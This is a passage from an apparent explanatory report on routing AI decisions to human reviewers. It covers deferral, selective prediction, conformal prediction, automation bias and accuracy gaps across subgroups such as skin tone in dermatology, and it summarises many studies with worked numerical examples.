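Without the AI, the dermatologists' lists included the right disease 38% of the time and the primary-care physicians' lists 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV), a relative drop of about 10% for the dermatologists and 22% for the primary-care physicians. The dermatologists' drop was statistically significant for their leading diagnosis but not for the full list.

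Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. The dermatologists would also have ordered fewer biopsies on dark skin than on light skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, and more for eczema, which is not life-threatening.

The AI came in two versions. The ordinary version named the right disease 47% of the time and was about equally accurate across skin tones. To imitate a future system, the researchers made a second version by replacing many of the wrong answers with right ones, which raised accuracy to 84%. On the eight main diseases, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without the AI and 36% with the ordinary version's suggestions. For the primary-care physicians, the figure rose from 13% to 22%.

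But the AI's help widened the primary-care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly. Since the AI was about as accurate on dark skin as on light, the difference probably lies in how the primary-care physicians used its suggestions. The researchers suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Adding a human to a model that has no gap can therefore introduce one.

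In the experiment, the ordinary AI was right more often than the dermatologists, so group-based deferral that sent photographs of dark skin to an unaided dermatologist instead might have made the diagnoses worse. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, because the AI chose among nine categories while they had to come up with the disease themselves. A dermatologist who meets the patient can also ask questions, adjust the light and touch the skin. But a clinic that sends photographs to a remote dermatologist would have a setup quite close to the experiment's.

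The choice of reviewer also matters. Dermatologists working without AI were five points more accurate in their leading diagnoses than primary-care physicians using the ordinary AI, but four points less accurate than primary-care physicians using the enhanced AI. So a comparison between reviewers and a model can go out of date when the model improves.

In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (2026), Ding, Chin and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students, including Groh's. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Ding and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, because the studies differed widely in method and quality and only three measured misdiagnosis in real care. Eight of the 16 studies tested medical students, who would not be chosen as reviewers, and only three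 tested dermatologists.

The split depends partly on the disease. Doctors and students were worse at recognising skin cancers, eczema, shingles and Lyme disease on darker skin. They were as good or better at recognising lupus and two fungal infections, perhaps because these are more common in patients with darker skin or change its colour more visibly. Reviewers at a clinic that checks for skin cancer will probably do worse on darker skin too, while those at a clinic that treats scalp infections might not.

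All the studies took place in North America or Europe, and none in a setting where most patients have darker skin. We therefore can't tell from them whether reviewers do worse on darker skin because they lack practice or because diseases are harder to see on it. If reviewers lack practice, the clinic can choose a dermatologist who regularly treats patients with dark skin. If the photograph doesn't show the disease clearly, having another person look at it will add little, and the patient needs an examination or a biopsy.

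Deferral can still help when reviewers are also less accurate for some groups. If the clinic's dermatologist finds 89% of cancers on light skin and 85% on dark skin, patients with dark skin are still far better off than with a model that finds 60% of theirs. But if the model's accuracy differs by only a few points between groups, the dermatologist's four-point drop could easily cancel the benefit.

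### Whether people correct a biased model

A second read relies on the reviewer to overrule the model when it is wrong. Hiring experiments are a useful test of this because researchers can build a known bias into the model's advice and see whether people correct for it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to read five men's résumés and pick three to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. People chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or the advice favoured neither group. When the AI recommended only candidates from one group, people favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even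 people who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. A dermatologist has better grounds to disagree with the AI, because the lesion itself is evidence. But each recommendation in the experiment looked reasonable, and the bias was visible only in the pattern across candidates. Similarly, a reviewer who checks one all-clear at a time can't see a performance gap between groups.

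Professionals did not do much better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate, but participants were equally likely to follow either.

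Participants who decided alone favoured women somewhat. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women instead. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by complying. Advice can therefore change the direction of a group's outcomes even when reviewers often reject it. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences; Germans, for example, favoured German applicants.

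*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and calls for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the clinic, such guidance could tell the dermatologist that the model misses 40% of cancers on dark skin, so an all-clear for a patient with dark skin is weak evidence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a similar idea in a mock parole task. Non-experts saw the AI's recommendation alongside an explanation that indicated low or high bias, and the explanations improved fairness.

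Some reviewers do reduce a model's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined recruiters on Denmark's largest job portal, using a score on which higher values mean fairer treatment of men and women. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791, and the groups of candidates they found through their own searches scored 0.813. Combining both methods gave the fairest results. These recruiters could look beyond the AI's list, which a dermatologist checking a single photograph can't do.

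Reviewers may also catch more of the model's errors when the answer is easy to verify. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check debt cases for items such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, and found that they relied only slightly too much on wrong AI recommendations. A reviewer can check an address against the file, but confirming whether a mole is cancerous takes a biopsy.

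Research on AI in courts also suggests that people's reliance on algorithms varies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and a study of judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Neither figure measures whether people disagreed with the tool in the right cases. In another experiment it cites, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

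### How the caseload affects reviewers

A reviewer's miss rate varies. Suppose the reviewers for group B miss 9% of cancers when fresh and 15% at the end of a long session. If the model misses 12%, deferring to the reviewers would help patients at the start of the session and harm them at the end.

Methods for learning to defer generally treat a reviewer's accuracy as constant, according to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they read more cases. In one simulation, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and then declines towards 50%. Their routing rule takes into account how many cases a person has already read, and can leave a hard case with the AI when the person is too tired to do better. It outperformed rules that assume constant accuracy.

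The researchers built the fatigue into the simulation, so the result shows how much it helps to allow for fatigue if people tire in this way. It doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire. The researchers also mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. For the invented clinic, 1,000 extra photographs a year is about four per working day, which is unlikely to exhaust anyone. If the clinic saved them for one session a month, the dermatologist would have to read about 83 in a row.

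Routing also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Methods that defer difficult cases tend to pick out those from the rarer class, meaning cases where the correct answer is the less common one. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tried three such methods on chest X-rays. When the model decided 90% of cases, the methods sent a person 38% to 48% of the X-rays from the rarer class.

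To find out how a skewed mix affects people, the team asked participants to classify photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The analysis covers 226 people, who each saw 150 photographs of the kind that one deferral method had sent to human reviewers. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups saw photographs from the same two pools, and participants received no feedback on their answers.

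People did worse on whichever class made up most of the photographs they saw. Their accuracy on smooth galaxies was 62% when 90% of the photographs were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced mix and 65% to 66% with the skewed ones, mainly because people with a skewed mix saw more of the class they did worse on. Accuracy didn't fall over the 150 photographs, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

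The researchers suspect that people grew suspicious of long runs of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. The longer someone in the skewed groups had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the drop in accuracy.

The experiment varied the balance of classes, not of demographic groups, so it doesn't show what happens when a dermatologist sees mostly patients with dark skin. In the clinic, group-based deferral would barely change the balance of classes, since 4% of the dark-skin photographs show cancer and 5% of all photographs do. A second read of only the photographs that the model cleared would change it more, because 2% of those (16 of 784) show cancer.

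Pesenti's team cite studies of airport screening and mammography in which people more often overlook a target when it is rare, which is a different error from the one in the galaxy experiment. The dermatologist will miss more of the 16 cancers if she behaves like those screeners, or raise more false alarms among the 768 patients without cancer if she behaves like the galaxy classifiers. Missed cancers seem the more likely problem, because the mammography evidence comes from real screening, while the galaxy experiment tested lay people on an unfamiliar task.

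Pesenti's team suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven. The clinic could also add old photographs with known cancers to the dermatologist's caseload. This would make cancers less rare and show how many the dermatologist misses.

### Whether reviewers should see the model's answer

Bondi and colleagues varied what they told people about each photograph. With no information from the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time. When people were told that the AI had deferred the photograph, but not its answer, accuracy rose to 61.9%. The researchers think the notice may have led people to expect a hard case and concentrate. Showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy on average, whether or not people knew about the deferral.

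This is *anchoring*, in which seeing an answer shifts a person's judgement towards it. When people saw the AI's answer without a notice of deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The gain was smaller than the loss because people already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, which left less room for its answer to help. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

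On these figures, showing the AI's answer improves accuracy only if the AI is right on more than 63% of cases (8.7 ÷ 13.8). The clinic's model is right on 79% of the dark-skin photographs, so showing its answers should make the dermatologist slightly more accurate overall. But the model is right on only 60% of the cancers, so the dermatologist would be slightly less accurate on those. The exact numbers won't carry over from spotting animals to dermatology, but the calculation shows how displaying the model's answers could improve results on a test of overall accuracy while causing the dermatologist to miss more cancers.

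Hiding the AI's answer can cause errors too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three, and an AI scored each condition separately. The clinicians first treated three patients without the AI. For six more patients, about half the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, a message that the model was deferring to the clinician replaced its wrong scores and a few of its right ones. The table covers the conditions whose scores were hidden from this second group.

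| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they left out | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and make more omissions, an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Withholding the scores removed the extra treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The extra omissions came mostly from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice. The cases without AI always came first, so order may explain some of the difference from the top row, but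 the other two displays were assigned at random.

The deferral notice helped in Bondi's experiment, where the AI withheld its only answer. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw scores for some diseases but not others, which may have drawn their attention to the diseases with scores. If a hospital doesn't trust its model on one disease in one subgroup, it might therefore do better to hide all the model's scores for those patients than to hide only the score for that disease.

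Another problem with sending the dermatologist only the photographs that the model cleared is that she then knows the model's answer for each one. The clinic could instead send her all 1,000 dark-skin photographs without saying which ones the model flagged. She would have 216 more to read, but she wouldn't know the model's answers, and the share of cancers in her caseload would rise from 2% to 4%.

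Groh and colleagues had doctors enter their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestion, which lets them benefit from it with less risk of anchoring. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it less than 2% of the time. Doctors were nine percentage points less likely to put the AI's suggestion first when the button for doing so was moved from the top of the list to the bottom. Because the suggestions were often right, this change lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care physicians, more than the accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

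## Can the model's own confidence pick out the cases that need a person?

Confidence-based routing could avoid two weaknesses of group-based routing. Staff wouldn't need to know who belongs to a group, and the dermatologist wouldn't spend most of her time on photographs that the model got right. But it helps a subgroup only if the model's confidence is low on its errors in that subgroup.

### How selective prediction works

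Selective prediction needs a measure of confidence and a threshold below which the model abstains. A simple measure for the clinic's model is the score itself when the model flags a photograph (0.5 or above) and 1 minus the score when it gives an all-clear. The patient with a score of 0.4 got an all-clear with a confidence of 0.6. If the clinic sets the confidence threshold at 0.8, the model abstains and a dermatologist decides her case. The cancer that scored 0.02 got an all-clear with a confidence of 0.98, which still stands under that threshold.

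If *c* is the model's confidence in a case and *τ* is the threshold, two figures describe the result:

coverage = P(*c* ≥ *τ*)

error among answered cases = P(answer is wrong, given *c* ≥ *τ*)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to leave fewer errors among the remaining answers. A clinic that can review 1,000 of 10,000 photographs can pick the threshold that gives 90% coverage on old cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this step *coverage-calibration*.

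The clinic can also work out the threshold from costs. *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 and 1970, is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error costs £500 and a review costs £50, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If missing a cancer costs 100 times as much as a review, the dermatologist should check every all-clear with a cancer risk above 1%. The cost of abstaining should include the cost of the reviewer's own errors. Learning to defer tries to predict those errors case by case.

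Chow's rule needs the true chance of an error, and a model's score can be far from it. The clinic's model flags 2,361 photographs, each with a score of at least 0.5, but only 461 of them (20%) show cancer. Language models can state a confidence when asked, but this can also be far from the true chance of being right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on legal questions, some of which had no correct option. The model still picked an option in 60% of those, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Having it abstain when its confidence was below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but the researchers needed labelled data to find that threshold.

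Accuracy among answered cases can also rise mainly because the model answers easy healthy cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model's accuracy on gastrointestinal images rose from 68% to 85% when it answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Specificity rose from 85% to 99%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it answered.

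### How abstaining can lower accuracy in a subgroup

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and then starts to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, using the same threshold for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers with no abstaining | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Cases the model still answers | 800 | 60 | 860 |
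| Right answers among these | 768 (96%) | 30 (50%) | 798 (93%) |
| Cases sent to a person | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Of these, cases the model had wrong | 58 (58%) | 10 (25%) | 68 (49%) |

Sending the model's least confident cases to a person raises overall accuracy on the remaining cases from 87% to 93%, but lowers accuracy in group B from 60% to 50%. The model was wrong on most of the cases sent from group A but right on three-quarters of those sent from group B, so confident mistakes made up a larger share of the group B answers that remained.

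The model still makes fewer errors in group B than before, 30 instead of 40, because it answers fewer of the group's cases. If reviewers get 20% of the cases they review wrong in both groups, they add 20 errors in group A and 8 in group B. Group A's overall error rate then falls from 10% to 5.8%, but group B's falls only from 40% to 38%.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that a higher threshold can be relied on to raise accuracy exactly when the cases in any band of confidence are no more accurate than all the cases above that band. Accuracy among answered cases is a weighted average of the two sets, so dropping the band raises the average only if the band is less accurate than the rest. Doku calls a violation of this condition an *inversion zone*. Group B has one, because the 40 cases that drop out are 75% right and the 60 that remain are 50% right. Across the whole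 population, the dropped cases are 51% right and the rest are 93% right, so a check on everyone together would find no problem at this threshold. Doku advises checking the condition on held-out data before deployment, and a deployer who is worried about a subgroup has to run the check on that subgroup alone.

### Where the finding comes from

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this problem in real datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Their five datasets covered hair colour in celebrity photographs, toxic online comments, photographs of birds, fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each contained a misleading cue. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

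The researchers defined each group by the correct answer and the cue together. One X-ray group was patients who had the fluid but no tube or other support device. These groups are narrower than "women" or "patients with dark skin", so the results don't directly show what happens to a demographic group. But everyone in that X-ray group has the fluid, so accuracy there is the model's sensitivity for those patients, which is often what a hospital most needs to know.

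As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell on the celebrity photographs and went up and down on the comments, birds and X-rays. On the sentence pairs, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Measuring confidence a second way, by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied, gave similar results.

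Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of *τ*, the model abstains on cases with margins between −*τ* and *τ*. If *F*(*m*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of *m* or less, accuracy among the answered cases is

*A*(*τ*) = (1 − *F*(*τ*)) ÷ (*F*(−*τ*) + 1 − *F*(*τ*))

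The numerator counts the confident right answers, and the denominator counts all the confident answers. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the threshold is one standard deviation. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 98% in one group and from 60% to 68% in another, but falls from 40% to 32% in a third group. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstaining helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and harms one that starts below. The groups it helps can also benefit unequally. In the bell-curve example, the error rate falls by about four-fifths in the 90% group and by only a fifth in the 60% group.

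Group B in the table starts at 60% accuracy and still gets worse, which requires a skewed distribution of margins with a long tail of confident errors. The margins of the worst groups in the bird and X-ray datasets were skewed the same way. Accuracy for these groups started above 50%, rose at first as the model abstained more, and then fell.

To judge whether abstaining favoured some groups, the researchers compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them at random across groups. In the table's example, this would raise group B's accuracy to about 74%. The real models were substantially less accurate than this on the worst-performing group. Matching the comparison is hard when the initial gap is large. Group B has four times group A's error rate, so to do better than the comparison, it would need at least four times as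 large a share of its cases at the lowest confidence levels, and even that might not be enough.

The researchers then trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, using *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation). Before any abstaining, these models had much more similar accuracy across groups. When they abstained, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently, about as fast as in the random comparison, though it fell slightly short on birds and X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, but not for new cases. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it helps only a deployer who can retrain the model or persuade the developer to.

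### How often models abstain in each group

When a model's confidence decides which cases go to a person, the model may be too confident about a group's cases and send too few of its errors for review, or it may have low confidence in so many of them that the group gets most of the reviews. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence thresholds have a disparate impact on small subgroups, for which a model has little evidence. Its method pools evidence from the broader groups that a small subgroup belongs to, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent answer.

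Abstaining on more cases doesn't by itself make results more equal across groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for measuring uncertainty, found that abstaining reduced overall error but did not balance outcomes between demographic groups. On five of its six fairness measures, a method that never abstained did best. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that abstaining can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

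Few researchers report abstention rates by group. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) estimates age from face photographs and children's hand X-rays. Its ethics statement says the method may abstain at different rates across groups, but the researchers did not check whether it does.

*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next maths question correctly. Each model left its least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher. When pupils were ranked by ability and split into quarters, the models left between 16% and 23% of predictions in each quarter to the teacher. The share was lowest for the weakest pupils, at 16% to 17%. The models' error rate was 1.45 to 1.6 times as high on the predictions left to the teacher as on the rest.

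The researchers call these similar abstention rates fair, and the rates do rule out a model that sends weak pupils' cases to teachers by default. But they don't show that the models catch a similar share of the errors for weak and strong pupils. The team found that abstained cases had more errors at each level of question difficulty, but did not report the same check for each level of pupil ability. If the models make more errors on weak pupils, a 16% abstention rate may be too low for those pupils.

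### Scores that mean the same in every group

In the clinic, the model's all-clear is less reliable for dark-skin patients. Of the 6,855 light-skin photographs the model clears, 23 show cancer, or 0.3%. Of the 784 dark-skin photographs it clears, 16 do, or 2%. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a review, then under Chow's rule the average light-skin all-clear should stand and the average dark-skin one should go to a reviewer. Group membership matters here because it changes the probability of an error in a way the model's score doesn't reflect.

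A score is *calibrated by group* if it matches the true frequency in each group. Among patients with a score of 0.1, for example, 10% should have cancer whether their skin is light or dark. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, by Lee and colleagues (2021), proves that with such scores, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy in any group. A confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right in every group, so a higher threshold removes the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. Raising the threshold also never lowers *precision*, the share of positive answers that are right. The proof doesn't cover sensitivity, so the clinic would still have to count missed cancers.

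Lee and colleagues train a model so that group membership adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the model's internal features provide. The method needs group labels only for the training data. On X-rays, it reduced a measure of the precision gap between groups from 0.064 to 0.031 with no loss of accuracy. Group DRO increased that gap to 0.080, so a method that helps with one type of error can make another worse. On census data from which the researchers had deliberately removed nearly all the high earners of one sex, Lee and colleagues' method reduced the gap from 0.220 to 0.021, but a measure of overall accuracy fell from 0.931 to 0.887.

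Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, extended the work to models that predict a number. In data on annual medical expenses, when the model abstained more often, its predictions got better for women, the majority, and worse for men. They built a small example to show how this can happen. As a certain input rises, outcomes become less predictable in the majority group, which makes up 90% of people, and more predictable in the minority. A model that learns one measure of uncertainty for everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so among minority cases, it is most confident about the ones that are hardest to predict. Leaving that input out of the uncertainty measure fixed the problem but made errors slightly larger overall.

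Shah and colleagues propose that when any such system decides fewer cases itself, its error on those cases must fall in every subgroup. They prove that a model meets this standard if, given its internal features, the outcome has the same average and the same spread in every group. Their methods need group labels during training but not afterward.

A deployer who can't retrain the model can recalibrate its scores by looking up how often past patients in the same group with similar scores had cancer. This requires knowing the patient's group at the time of the decision and having enough cancer cases at each score level, but the clinic sees only 40 cancers on dark skin a year. Calibration also can't add information that the scores lack. If the model's scores in group B were unrelated to whether it was right, everyone in the group would have a calibrated confidence of 60%, and any threshold above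 that would send them all to a person.

### Separate thresholds and review rates

Another remedy is to give each group its own threshold. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that lets the deployer choose each group's abstention rate, then finds the most accurate rule that meets those rates. As in Chow's rule, the model abstains on a range of uncertain scores, but the range's centre and width depend on the group. The method works on top of an existing model. It requires each person's group at the time of the decision and extra cases from each group. These cases can be unlabelled, so a deployer can collect plenty from a small group without paying for biopsies.

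With data that lacks correct answers, a method can guarantee how many cases are reviewed, but not that they are the right ones. In group B, where the model's confidence is misleading, raising the threshold would only send more correct answers to reviewers until it reached the confident errors. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that their approach assumes reviewers are accurate and fair. Their rule forces the model to give positive answers at the same rate in every group, which makes sense for some loan or hiring decisions but not for a disease that is more common in one group.

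Separate thresholds should work best when the model ranks patients well within each group but gives one group higher scores than another. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well in each racial group but had different error rates when one threshold was used for all groups. It also cites work in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. A hospital should therefore recheck thresholds that a developer set elsewhere.

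Software might supply the group label. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends grading skin tone from the image with a classifier, then using a threshold for that tone to outline diseased skin. It cites classifiers with more than 95% balanced accuracy. This would spare the clinic's nurse a task, but the classifier's errors would put some patients on the wrong threshold.

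### Conformal prediction and review rates

*Conformal prediction* uses data to set the threshold. The model gives a set of answers rather than one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer in at least a chosen percentage of cases, such as 90%. Researchers call this percentage coverage, but this report uses *hit rate* to avoid confusion with the share of cases that the model decides.

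The developer takes past cases that the model did not train on and, for each one, calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The developer then finds the cutoff that about 90% of these values fall below. For a new case, the same calculation gives a value for each possible answer, and the set includes every answer whose value is at or below the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and the model gives cancer a probability of 0.6. The values are 0.4 for cancer and 0.6 for no cancer, so the set contains both answers and the case goes to a person. If the model gives cancer a probability of 0.8, the values are 0.2 and 0.8, so the set contains only cancer and the model decides. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.7.

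If new cases resemble past ones, the guarantee holds on average across everyone, but one group can still fall below 90%. Mondrian conformal prediction extends the guarantee to each group by calculating a separate cutoff for each. The group with more errors then usually gets a higher cutoff and more reviews. If the cutoffs were 0.6 for group A and 0.85 for group B, a case with a confidence of 0.8 would go to a person only if it came from group B.

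*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) measured the effect on six standard datasets using simulated reviewers. The table gives the differences between two groups in percentage points.

| Prediction task | Review-rate gap, shared cutoff | Review-rate gap, cutoff per group | Hit-rate gap, shared cutoff | Hit-rate gap, cutoff per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (recent US survey) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
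| Income (1994 US census) | 5.1 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Response to bank marketing | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 5.7 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| German credit | 6.1 | 24.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Taiwanese credit | 3.4 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The gap in review rates widened on all six datasets, and the gap in hit rates narrowed on only two. The guarantee sets a minimum for each group but doesn't make the groups equal. Cutoffs from small samples are also unreliable. The German credit data, for example, left only about 100 cases for setting the cutoffs of both sexes. With separate cutoffs, 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other went to a person.

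Equal hit rates also don't make the model's own decisions equally reliable. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so every miss comes from a case that the model decides. If both sexes in the German data had a hit rate of exactly 90%, the model would be wrong on 16% of the cases it decided for the sex with more reviews (10 ÷ 60.9) and on 12% for the other (10 ÷ 85.6). A deployer who wants to limit errors among the cases the model decides has to measure those errors directly.

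People can also use the sets as advice, but larger sets help less. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people one of three tasks: guessing someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, guessing it from a short biography, or recognising emotion in a voice. Some worked alone and others saw sets of likely answers. With photographs, using separate cutoffs for each age group reduced the hit-rate gap from 11.4 to 2.6 points, but increased the difference in average set size from 0.75 answers to 3.16. When people saw sets made with a shared cutoff, their odds of a right answer were 34% higher than working alone for photographs of younger people and 8% higher for photographs of older people. With separate cutoffs, the odds were 37% higher for younger people and 9% lower for older people. Taken by itself, the result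 for older people was not statistically significant, but separate cutoffs made the benefit more unequal in all three tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making set sizes equal across groups. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached a similar conclusion using language models as stand-ins for people. They got a good balance between accuracy and fairness by clustering answers of similar difficulty and giving each cluster its own cutoff. This method needs no demographic label for new cases. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce disparities while keeping the guarantee for each group.

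This advice doesn't directly apply to deferral. With two possible answers, equal set sizes mean equal review rates, but a group in which the model makes four times as many errors probably needs more reviews. In Cresswell's experiment, a person made every decision, and a larger set gave them vaguer advice. In the clinic, a larger set would have a dermatologist decide instead of the model, which helps if she is more accurate. Whether unequal review rates are unjust is a separate question, since a review can protect a patient or merely delay her treatment.

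### When confidence can replace group membership

The clinic can route cases by the model's confidence instead of by group if most of the model's errors in the subgroup fall below the confidence threshold and the rest are few enough to accept. It can test this on old photographs with biopsy results by counting how many of the 16 missed cancers on dark skin would have gone to the dermatologist. If 12 would have, the estimated share is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. One year of data is therefore too little, and the clinic should keep sending the whole group to the dermatologist until it has more. It needs to know patients' skin tones for the test, but not for routing afterwards.

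The clinic should repeat the test when its cameras, patients or model change. Doku found that confidence based on the amount of past data worked well when the problem was missing data, but did no better than abstaining at random on film ratings after tastes had shifted. Measures based on disagreement between several models did better but still failed in some cases.

Confidence can't replace group membership in choosing cases for review when the model is confidently wrong. This may happen if the model relies on a misleading cue or if its training data didn't include the form a disease takes in the group. To catch the cancer that scored 0.02, the clinic would need a confidence threshold above 0.98, which could send most of its patients to the dermatologist. Confidence is also an unsafe substitute when the subgroup is too small to test, because nobody would notice if it failed.

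A deployer can also combine the two signals. The table compares ways to use 140 reviews in the example with groups A and B. The comparison assumes that reviewers get 20% of cases wrong and that the model is wrong on 58% of the 40 group A cases where it is least confident, the same share as among the 100 cases it abstained on before.

| Cases sent to a person | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
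|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 |
| The 140 below the shared confidence threshold | 52 (6%) | 38 (38%) | 90 |
| All 100 from group B and the 40 least confident from group A | 75 (8%) | 20 (20%) | 95 |

Combining the signals leads to five more errors overall than using confidence alone, but it nearly halves the errors in group B.

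## How does a system learn which cases to send to a person?

Confidence-based routing doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that does badly on melanomas without pigment and a doctor who does even worse. The model should then answer despite its low confidence, because the doctor is more likely to miss the cancer. They call their remedy learning to defer.

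In this method, the developer trains the routing rule together with a classifier, which gives an answer for each case. The developer judges both by the combined system's errors, which are the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the reviewer's errors on the rest.

### The loss and the ideal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express this as a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For a case with features *x* (the photograph, say) and correct answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the reviewer's. The routing rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model keeps it. The loss is

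*L*(*h*, *r*) = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 0) + P(*m* ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 1)

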